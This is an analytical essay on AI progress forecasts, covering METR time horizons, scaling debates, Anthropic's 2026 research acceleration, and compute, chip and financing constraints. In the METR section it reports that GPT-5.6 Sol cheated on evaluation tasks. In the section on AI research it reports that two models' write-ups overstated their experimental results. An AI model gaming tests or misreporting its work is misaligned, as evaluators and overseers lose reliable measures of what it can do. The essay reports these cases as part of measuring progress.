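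Before leaving Meta in 2025, its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by ..." (large language models). Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes the alternative he is pursuing at the start-up AMI Labs. LeCun's design would learn to predict a compressed description of what happens next, without irrelevant detail, rather than the next token. A second system would use those predictions to plan actions and learn from the results. Meta's V-JEPA 2, an early version, let a robot move specified objects it had never seen before.

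LeCun's strongest evidence is how little experience people need. The Transformer article's author passed a driving test after about 50 hours of supervised practice, whereas Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. The 2026 results in mathematics don't narrow that gap, because the models behind them were trained on far more text than any person could read. But they show that a system can make discoveries without learning as efficiently as a human. Whether AGI requires such efficiency depends on the work. A model that learned accounting in training can prepare accounts, but it may do badly at picking up one firm's unwritten habits in its first week. LeCun could still be right about work that requires this kind of learning, though AMI Labs has yet to show that its approach does better.

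Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of scaling, thinks events have already proved him right. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, he reports that Altman said in early 2026 he would bet that there is another architecture to find, as big an improvement on the transformer as the transformer was on the networks before it. The title overstates this, because Altman said he expected such a breakthrough to exist, not that AGI depended on it. Marcus also writes that scaling "would not lead to AGI — and it hasn't". Scaling had not produced AGI when he wrote that, but the absence of AGI in 2026 is not evidence that scaling will never produce it.

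*Misplaced panic over AI progress* credits much of the recent progress, including that of Anthropic's Mythos, to symbolic tools, such as programs that run and check a model's code, and less to scaling. The tools clearly help, but they can't lower a pretrained model's loss, which developers measure with no tools attached. Mythos Preview's loss was about a tenth lower than that of Anthropic's early 2025 models, so the underlying model had improved too. The published figures don't show how much of Mythos Preview's extra ability came from the tools and how much from the better model.

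Scott Alexander takes a different line in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AGI needs a new paradigm, and asks how long one would take to arrive. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about T more. In its usual form, the chance of waiting more than t further years is

P = T / (T + t)

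The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote. With T = 9, the chance that an equally important advance arrives within three years is 1 − 9/12, or 25%. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the same calculation gives a 25% chance within about five years. Alexander thinks the true waiting times are shorter, because the field has far more researchers than it used to and AI is beginning to help them. Companies also already own the computers a new method would need.

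The argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks AGI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm, but it doesn't support the idea that AGI is inevitable on any particular schedule. The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for an advance as big as the transformer, and a 25% chance of waiting more than 48 years for one as big as deep learning. The argument also assumes that the next big advance will be the one AGI needs, but AGI might need several.

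Alexander adds that if scaling stalls, companies will spend a few months trying the ideas they already have, and progress will resume. Something similar happened in 2024, when OpenAI released o1 two months before the reports about Orion appeared, and the ability index kept rising while the loss stayed flat. But reasoning models were an easy case, since they are ordinary language models with additional training. A replacement for the transformer would probably take longer to develop, and nobody yet knows whether any of the ideas now under study would work.

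## The length of tasks AI can do, and the faster progress at Anthropic in 2026

It is hard to tell from a model's loss or index score what work the model could take over from a person. In March 2025 METR introduced a measure that is easier to interpret, called the time horizon. It is the length of task that a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a person. Time horizons have doubled at fairly regular intervals since 2019, so this is the trend in AI that looks most like Moore's law.

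### How METR measures a time horizon

METR needed tasks easy enough for the models of 2019 and hard enough for recent ones. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes the original set of 170. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, 97 are mostly programming tasks that take between about a minute and 30 hours, and seven are AI research problems that take at least eight hours. METR timed skilled people on most of the tasks and estimated the rest. It then ran each model on the tasks and fitted a curve to the results:

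P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people time t, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which P is one half.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours and succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 70 minutes. These figures imply that b is about 0.6. On the same curve, the model would finish about a third of the tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, and it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 20 seconds. The curve is unreliable at such extremes, but it shows why a model with a 12-hour horizon can't take over every job that lasts less than 12 hours.

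### From half a minute to half a day

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | No reliable figure |

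METR first estimated that AI's time horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 it revised the task set, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. With the revised set, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period but only 131 days since 2023. A 196-day doubling time multiplies the time horizon by 3.6 a year, and a 131-day one by almost 7. Some of the apparent speed-up came from the change in tasks, since the old set gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023.

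When Claude Opus 4.5 held the record for the longest time horizon, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made predictions for 2026. The long-run trend implied that the record would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. About a month later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

If the time horizon keeps doubling, it follows the same formula as Moore's law, h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/T), with a doubling time T of between 131 and 196 days instead of two years. A working month of about 167 hours is 3.8 doublings beyond Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. A model would reach that horizon in mid-2027 at the faster rate and in early 2028 at the slower one. A working year of 2,000 hours would follow in late 2028 or early 2030.

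The individual measurements are much less exact than they look in the table. METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and said it was larger for the newest models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the range was from under two hours to over 20. A factor of two is one doubling, so it shifts a forecast date by only four to seven months. An error in the doubling time has a larger effect the further ahead the forecast goes.

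The bigger problem is that METR is running out of hard tasks. When a model completes almost all of them, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond the data. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated, which made its time horizon harder to measure. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

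About a third of the tasks in the main programming set also have published solutions, as Transformer points out. Models may have seen these solutions in training, in which case the measurements would overstate their time horizons. If newer models memorise more of what they have seen, the measured trend would also be too steep.

The choice of subject makes a larger difference. METR found similar time horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve viewing and operating a computer screen. At that ratio, a model with a 12-hour horizon for software would have a horizon of only 7 to 18 minutes for screen work, though the gap may have narrowed since METR measured it. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected in 2025 to people who treated the trend as a forecast of AGI within five years. Progress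 since then has been faster than the seven-month doubling time implied, which weakens the objection. But the trend is measured mostly on programming, so it can't show when AI will catch up on the work where it lags most.

### Whether ability has a unit

In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) raises a more basic problem with any graph of this kind. Claims that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall require a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI. A higher benchmark score usually means a better model, but we can't tell from the score how much better it is. For example, going from no scientific breakthroughs to breakthroughs in 1% of attempts could matter more than the next fifty percentage points.

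Time horizons have a unit, but it measures the length of tasks rather than the ability of the model. If the longest task a model can do goes from one hour to two, four and eight, progress is accelerating when we count hours and steady when we count doublings. No experiment can show which is the right way to count ability. Moore's law has less of this problem because it counts physical components, although even there twice as many transistors need not make a computer twice as useful.

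The objection is correct, and it affects every claim that AI is progressing "twice as fast". Predictions about thresholds, such as whether a model can do most remote work by 2030, are unaffected because they are yes-or-no questions that don't need a unit of ability.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether the pace of progress had changed on four measures: Epoch's capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight curves to the early data, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity on a specific date. They checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added a data point and repeated the process.

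On the first three measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Other curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and can't use outside tools, and developers have not concentrated their reward training on that kind of work. There was also only a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

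Lewis could rightly reply that a different scale would straighten any one of these curves. But three measures bend at about the time a new training method appears, which makes the choice of scale a less likely explanation. The speed-up may still be narrow, because all three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where reward training works best.

### How compute and better methods combine

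One way to deal with the lack of a unit is to measure progress in effective compute, which is the physical compute C multiplied by the gain in efficiency A. If training a model to reach a certain score would take 10²⁷ operations with the methods of two years ago but takes only 10²⁵ with today's, A is 100 at that score.

Compute and the efficiency of training methods can grow at the same time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a developer also triples its training compute each year, after two years it uses 9 times the compute with methods 36 times as efficient. Its effective compute has then grown 324-fold, compared with 36-fold if its compute had stayed constant. On a logarithmic scale, better methods account for 62% of the 324-fold growth and compute for 38%. If efficiency grew only threefold a year, as Genewein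 and colleagues assumed, the total would be 81-fold and each factor would account for half.

That last figure holds only if A is independent of C, and Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that it often isn't. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) starts from an earlier estimate that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed individual improvements from small models and measured how much worse the models became. Together, the improvements they tested increased efficiency by less than a factor of ten, and they estimated that others in the literature contributed a further factor of less than ten.

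Most of the missing gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage starts small and becomes very large as models grow. If, for example, the loss above the floor shrinks as C^(−0.10) for the LSTM and as C^(−0.15) for the transformer, where C is compute, then the multiple of compute the LSTM needs to match the transformer grows as C^0.5, or tenfold for every hundredfold increase in compute.

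*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay that draws on this work, lists the 2022 correction of the 2020 scaling law as another important gain. That gain came from fixing a mistake, so developers can't repeat it. Both examples count against the idea that efficiency improves by a fixed factor each year, whatever anyone does. They also make it hard to say how much of the progress came from compute and how much from methods, because the transformer would have been a minor improvement without large training runs, and those runs would have achieved much less without the transformer.

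### Anthropic's small training runs

Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is the clearest recent evidence that methods matter. The usual outside estimate for GPT-4, trained in 2022 and 2023, is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so these Claude models used at most about five times as much. If training compute had grown at Aschenbrenner's rate of half an order of magnitude a year, it would have exceeded 6 × 10²⁶ operations after three years.

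backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reward training. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong user, reasonably replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who worked on the 2020 scaling law with Kaplan, still thinks the compute in a training run predicts the pace of progress at the frontier less well than outsiders had expected, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. As AI takes over more of the research into methods, he thinks progress could speed up even if training runs hardly grow.

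These figures exclude the compute used for experiments, which Kaplan still considers vital. A developer copying a finished recipe could avoid most of the experimental compute that the company needed to discover it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied whether AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. Its researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute records and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers would not have been surprised if the true rate were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier one.

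The main public evidence of faster progress at Anthropic is the company's capabilities index. Its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. In NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR says there was as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

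A sudden jump can also look like a faster trend. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos and then a return to the old pace, but argues that the newer, unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump combined with a trend 1.63 times as steep fitted quite well. That would still be a marked acceleration, though smaller than METR's headline figure. Only about a year of data is available to distinguish a jump from a faster trend, and the index has no natural unit.

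According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also warned that the index could underestimate future progress if AI takes over more kinds of research.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Compute growing at a constant rate can still explain steady progress, but not why progress sped up. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace went from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8 and other causes 0.2. METR thought that other causes had played a larger part in late 2025.

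Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers, which is plausible, but it was also about to sell shares to the public and had commercial reasons to control what appeared. McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to say where it had relied on redacted material, so its assessment is much better evidence than a company's own announcement, though much weaker than a study that others could repeat.

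### From a twelvefold gain to a doubling

Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect than METR did. Those using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had estimated a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The numbers came partly from informal Slack polls, and METR treated them as very weak evidence. People can easily misjudge how much longer a task would have taken without help.

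Even if the estimates were right, the company would not move 12 times as fast. Suppose AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of 12 and leaves the rest unchanged. The overall speed-up is

S = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/12)

For the company to work twice as fast (S = 2), the share s has to be only about 55%. If the share rose to 90%, the company would work less than six times as fast, because the remaining tenth would take as long as before. *My picture of the present in AI*, an earlier outside estimate, used similar reasoning. It estimated that making engineers 1.6 times as fast sped up overall AI progress by only 15% to 20%, because engineering is only part of the labour and researchers also have to wait for experiments to run.

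In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development and took part in more than 90%, according to Anthropic's own measure, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Anthropic's analysis of its internal monitoring covered more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at the same time. Running these agents takes compute, so part of the progress that METR credits to AI labour also depended on compute, although that compute was not used to train the next model.

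### Research that AI could not do

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people and made few contributions of its own. Tests of original research fit that description. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew about the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

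In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

These tests are small, and they used weaker models than Anthropic was using internally by October. They don't contradict METR's finding, since an AI assistant can double a research team's output without coming up with any good ideas, but they are evidence against the view that AI could already replace the team. Even if an AI can write and debug an experiment in an hour, a person still has to decide which experiments are worth running and whether to believe the results, and that becomes the slowest part of the process.

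### Whether the acceleration feeds on itself

The main question for forecasters is whether faster research will produce better AI, which would speed up research again. Researchers call the extreme case, in which AI designs its successors without human help, recursive self-improvement. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, according to the subtitle of *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

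A simple model shows how such a short forecast can arise. Suppose each round of improvement doubles the pace of research and every round takes the same amount of work. If the first round takes six months, the next ones take three months, six weeks and so on, and the whole infinite series ends after a year. But if each round needs three times as much work as the last and the pace still only doubles, each round takes 1.5 times as long as the one before, and progress slows down. The outcome depends on whether the pace of research grows faster than the work each round needs. In the chip industry, the work needed rose steeply, and only a growing research effort kept progress steady.

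In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) examined the three links in the loop. Better models have to provide more research labour, the labour has to produce more useful research, and the research has to produce better models. He found the first link much stronger than he had thought. He was less sure of the second, because extra researchers, human or artificial, may end up waiting for compute to run their experiments. Anthropic's doubled pace shows that this shortage does not stop progress at once, but it could still do so later. The advantages of some of the best methods may also appear only at larger scales, as the transformer's did. Davidson now expects AI research to become fully automated sooner, but he calls an explosion of progress afterwards "far from inevitable".

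METR saw no major bottleneck in methods, compute or data for the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion. It said its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from as early as July had met it, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

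### Forecasts after the METR report

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR published an estimate, based on a simple model, that 99% of AI research would be automated in about 2032. In November several forecasters moved to much earlier dates. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, updated its forecasts on 10 November. All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

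These forecasts are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is speeding up research at one company, and the other forecasters read the same report. If METR's factor of two turned out to be 1.3, most of the November changes would lose much of their support. Even if the forecasters are right about AI research, they could be wrong about other work. AI research happens on computers, and a program can often measure its results, so models may master it well before work that lacks those advantages.

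The AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, though some of the companies involved were calling for such a slowdown at the time. Because the forecast depends on this assumption, it can't be evidence for the claim that AI can't be stopped.

### Whether compute alone is enough

The claim that adding compute to present methods will produce AGI assumes the methods stay fixed, but they have changed in every recent year. If efficiency improves about sixfold a year, methods that stopped improving in 2024 would have needed 36 times as much compute by 2026 to keep up. No company could have bought that many chips in two years, so the time horizons and index scores of 2026 can't be evidence of what compute would have achieved by itself.

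A defender of scaling can answer that compute also produces better methods, because companies use it to run experiments and, increasingly, to run the AI systems that design them. More chips would then lead to AGI indirectly. This argument has some merit, but it makes the claim depend on research, whose results nobody knows in advance. Scaling laws predict what a given method will do with ten times the compute, but no comparable law predicts how many new methods that compute will yield.

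The defender's version could become true if AI comes to do research without people, because more compute would then directly provide more research labour. Anthropic's experience shows that AI has begun to do this for engineering, but tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that in 2026 it was not yet producing original ideas without people. Until it does, compute will be enough only when combined with researchers who know how to use it.

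## The data-centre build-out: who pays for the growth in compute

Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At the pace of Moore's law, it would have grown about eightfold in that time. Most of the difference comes from higher spending, so further growth depends on whether companies keep spending more and whether chip factories and power stations can meet their demand.

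### More chips, longer runs and cheaper calculation

The compute used in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the length of the run. Epoch AI fitted a trend to each factor for leading models since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for just over a quarter.

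Faster chips also cost more, so buyers care about performance per dollar. This has grown an average of 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Most of the recent growth came in one jump, when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At that average rate, if compute grows fivefold a year, spending on a training run has to grow about 3.4-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.5-fold.

Growth at this rate soon produces enormous bills. Take slightly more cautious figures, with compute growing 4.5-fold a year and chips giving 1.35 times more per dollar. Spending then has to grow by 4.5/1.35, or about 3.33-fold, each year. If a run costs $1 billion today, a run on the same trend n years from now costs

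$1 billion × 3.33ⁿ

A company that starts with a budget of $1 billion would need about $400 billion after five years to keep up with the trend. The trend requires 1,845 times as much compute by then, but a budget of $1 billion would buy only 4.5 times as much.

Under Moore's law, the same money bought more computing power over time. The chip industry had to keep investing more, but it could recover the money by selling cheaper transistors to more people. In AI, by contrast, the buyer's spending on compute more than triples every year.

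The fivefold trend may already have slowed. Starting from GPT-4, it implies training runs of about 7 × 10²⁷ operations by late 2026. The largest run Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used far less. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has had little data on closed models since early 2025.

Total compute at the AI companies is better documented, and it has grown very quickly. OpenAI says its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million for all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. Much of this spending pays for experiments and for answering users, so a company's total compute can grow quickly while its largest training run doesn't.

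### The companies that decide

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips equal in computing power to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Google owned about a quarter of that power and Meta about a tenth. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and together they used 15% to 20% of the compute in operation.

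Because their share is still small, these two companies can grow faster than the chip industry by taking over capacity that others use now, but not for long. If they have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples, their share passes 80% within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as total production. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even if spending only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, around 7% of the world's current output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

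The supply side is much more concentrated. Nvidia designs chips that provide more than 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon design most of the rest. TSMC makes almost all of these chips at its factories in Taiwan, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains. TSMC also controls nearly all of the advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. The memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and the lithography machines come from ASML.

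According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic, the processors themselves. They could still get more processors by outbidding phone makers. But they were already buying nearly all the packaging and memory, so AI chip output could grow only as fast as suppliers of those parts built new capacity. Processors became scarce too in 2026. SemiAnalysis describes very tight supply in TSMC's 3-nanometre generation, which Google, Amazon and Nvidia all wanted for their new chips.

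### What would happen if one of them stopped

If one AI developer dropped out, little would probably change, because its rivals would rent its chips. Something close to this happened in 2026, when xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A cloud company that stopped buying chips would leave a bigger gap, but as long as chips are scarce, other buyers would take most of its orders.

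Losing Nvidia would hurt much more. Google's chips are an alternative, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power shipped through Broadcom, which supplies them, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Rival designers could in principle use Nvidia's manufacturing capacity at TSMC, but they would need time to prepare more chips for production, and customers would need time to adapt their software.

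If TSMC stopped production, the supply of new AI chips would fall to almost nothing. Samsung has begun to supply parts of Nvidia's data-centre range, but it could not replace TSMC for years. Research would continue on the chips already in data centres, but the stock of compute would almost stop growing. If ASML stopped production, the effect would come later, because chip makers could keep up production for a while with the machines they have, though they would find it hard to expand.

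ASML's output of lithography machines may limit the growth in compute even if nothing goes wrong. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, estimates that ASML makes about 70 extreme-ultraviolet machines a year and will struggle to exceed 100 by 2030, according to a report carried by Longport. Each machine lasts for years, so chip makers' capacity still rises, but by a similar amount each year rather than by a constant multiple. To keep AI compute growing exponentially, chip makers would have to give AI a larger share of their output and get more computing power from each wafer.

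The claim that growth in compute has "no single driver" is true of AI developers, which are largely replaceable, but not of their suppliers, two of which could each halt most of the growth.

### Power, chips, data and time

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. For each possible limit, the researchers estimated the largest training run it would allow by 2030:

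| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips for training | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside the computer | Depends on the network | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

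"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's, would probably be possible. Power was likely to run short first, followed by chips.

The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, which took 4 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,000 chips. Each chip needed 1,700 watts with its cooling and other equipment, or 27 megawatts in total. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is 5,000 times as large. The researchers expected chips to become four times as efficient, a switch to less precise arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. American power stations produced an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023, so the country has enough electricity in total. Getting several gigawatts to one place is harder, since even an aluminium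 smelter needs only about one gigawatt.

The researchers estimated data needs using Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, which makes the compute about 0.3 × D² for D tokens, so a hundred times the compute needs ten times the data. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations needs about 800 trillion tokens, while the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words. Images, video and AI-generated text could fill the gap, but nobody knows how useful they would be at that scale. The estimate for data has the widest range of the five.

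The last limit is that a model's layers have to run in sequence. Extra chips can process more text at once, but they can't make a layer start before the previous one has finished. Beyond a certain point, processing more text at once hardly improves training. Training won't reach this limit until well after 2030.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, reached similar conclusions about technology. It named investment as the largest uncertainty, because a training cluster that kept to the current trend would cost about $200 billion in 2030. It also acknowledged that extrapolating compute does not show when general intelligence will arrive.

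Longer training runs have mostly stopped adding to the growth in compute. Better chips and methods keep arriving, so a company that trains one model for two years risks losing to a rival that starts a year later. *AI in 2030* reports that frontier training runs have settled at around two months. If the number and speed of chips keep growing at the rates Epoch AI measured but runs don't get longer, training compute will grow only about 2.4-fold a year.

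Construction time is another constraint. xAI built the first stage of Colossus in 122 days, but a cluster of that size typically takes one to two years, according to Epoch AI, and a gigawatt site now takes about two years. As sites get larger, companies have to commit money further ahead of any revenue. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so matching the advance made in the six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years.

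Forecasts of physical limits have often been too pessimistic. In 2023, Asterisk calculated that training compute could only triple by 2030 if memory speed kept improving at its old rate. Within two and a half years, Grok 4 had been trained with about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4. Chip designers got round the problem with faster, more expensive memory, which by 2026 made up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components. The physical evidence supports several more years of growth, at a rate that depends on how much companies are willing to pay to get round each obstacle.

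### Borrowing against future revenue

Investors raised their forecasts for AI capital spending in 2026 from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown by 70% a year since 2023, while the cash from their operations has grown by only 23% a year. Epoch AI calculated that the five companies' capital spending would overtake their operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point, and Microsoft would not reach it until 2028. If both trends continued, the five companies' capital spending would be 38% higher than their operating cash a year after the crossover.

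All five are still profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its life. But they increasingly need outside funding. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder, and Reuters reported in November that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026.

AI developers have even less cash of their own, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains how loans finance Anthropic's compute. A company set up for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion in stages, buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed portion but required 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that has no guarantee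 and is repaid last. Another $15.2 billion of loans pays for five data centres, with Google guaranteeing part of the rent.

Anthropic's annualised revenue was less than $9 billion when it announced this programme in November 2025 and more than $47 billion by May 2026. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute, which seems right for 2026 and 2027. However, the guarantors are also the suppliers, so if demand for AI fell, Broadcom and Google would lose sales at the same time as they had to cover their customers' debts.

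The Bank of England warned about arrangements like this in late November, calling AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It thought this could help stress in one part of the system spread to others, and that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expect.

OpenAI's results show how far away those profits may be. The Next Web reported in November that the company had $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. According to The Wall Street Journal, its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

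### Export controls and local refusals

Governments can also limit compute deliberately. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms, because officials can count physical objects and keep them from particular buyers, while anyone can copy a file. Large data centres are also hard to hide, and only a few companies can make the parts.

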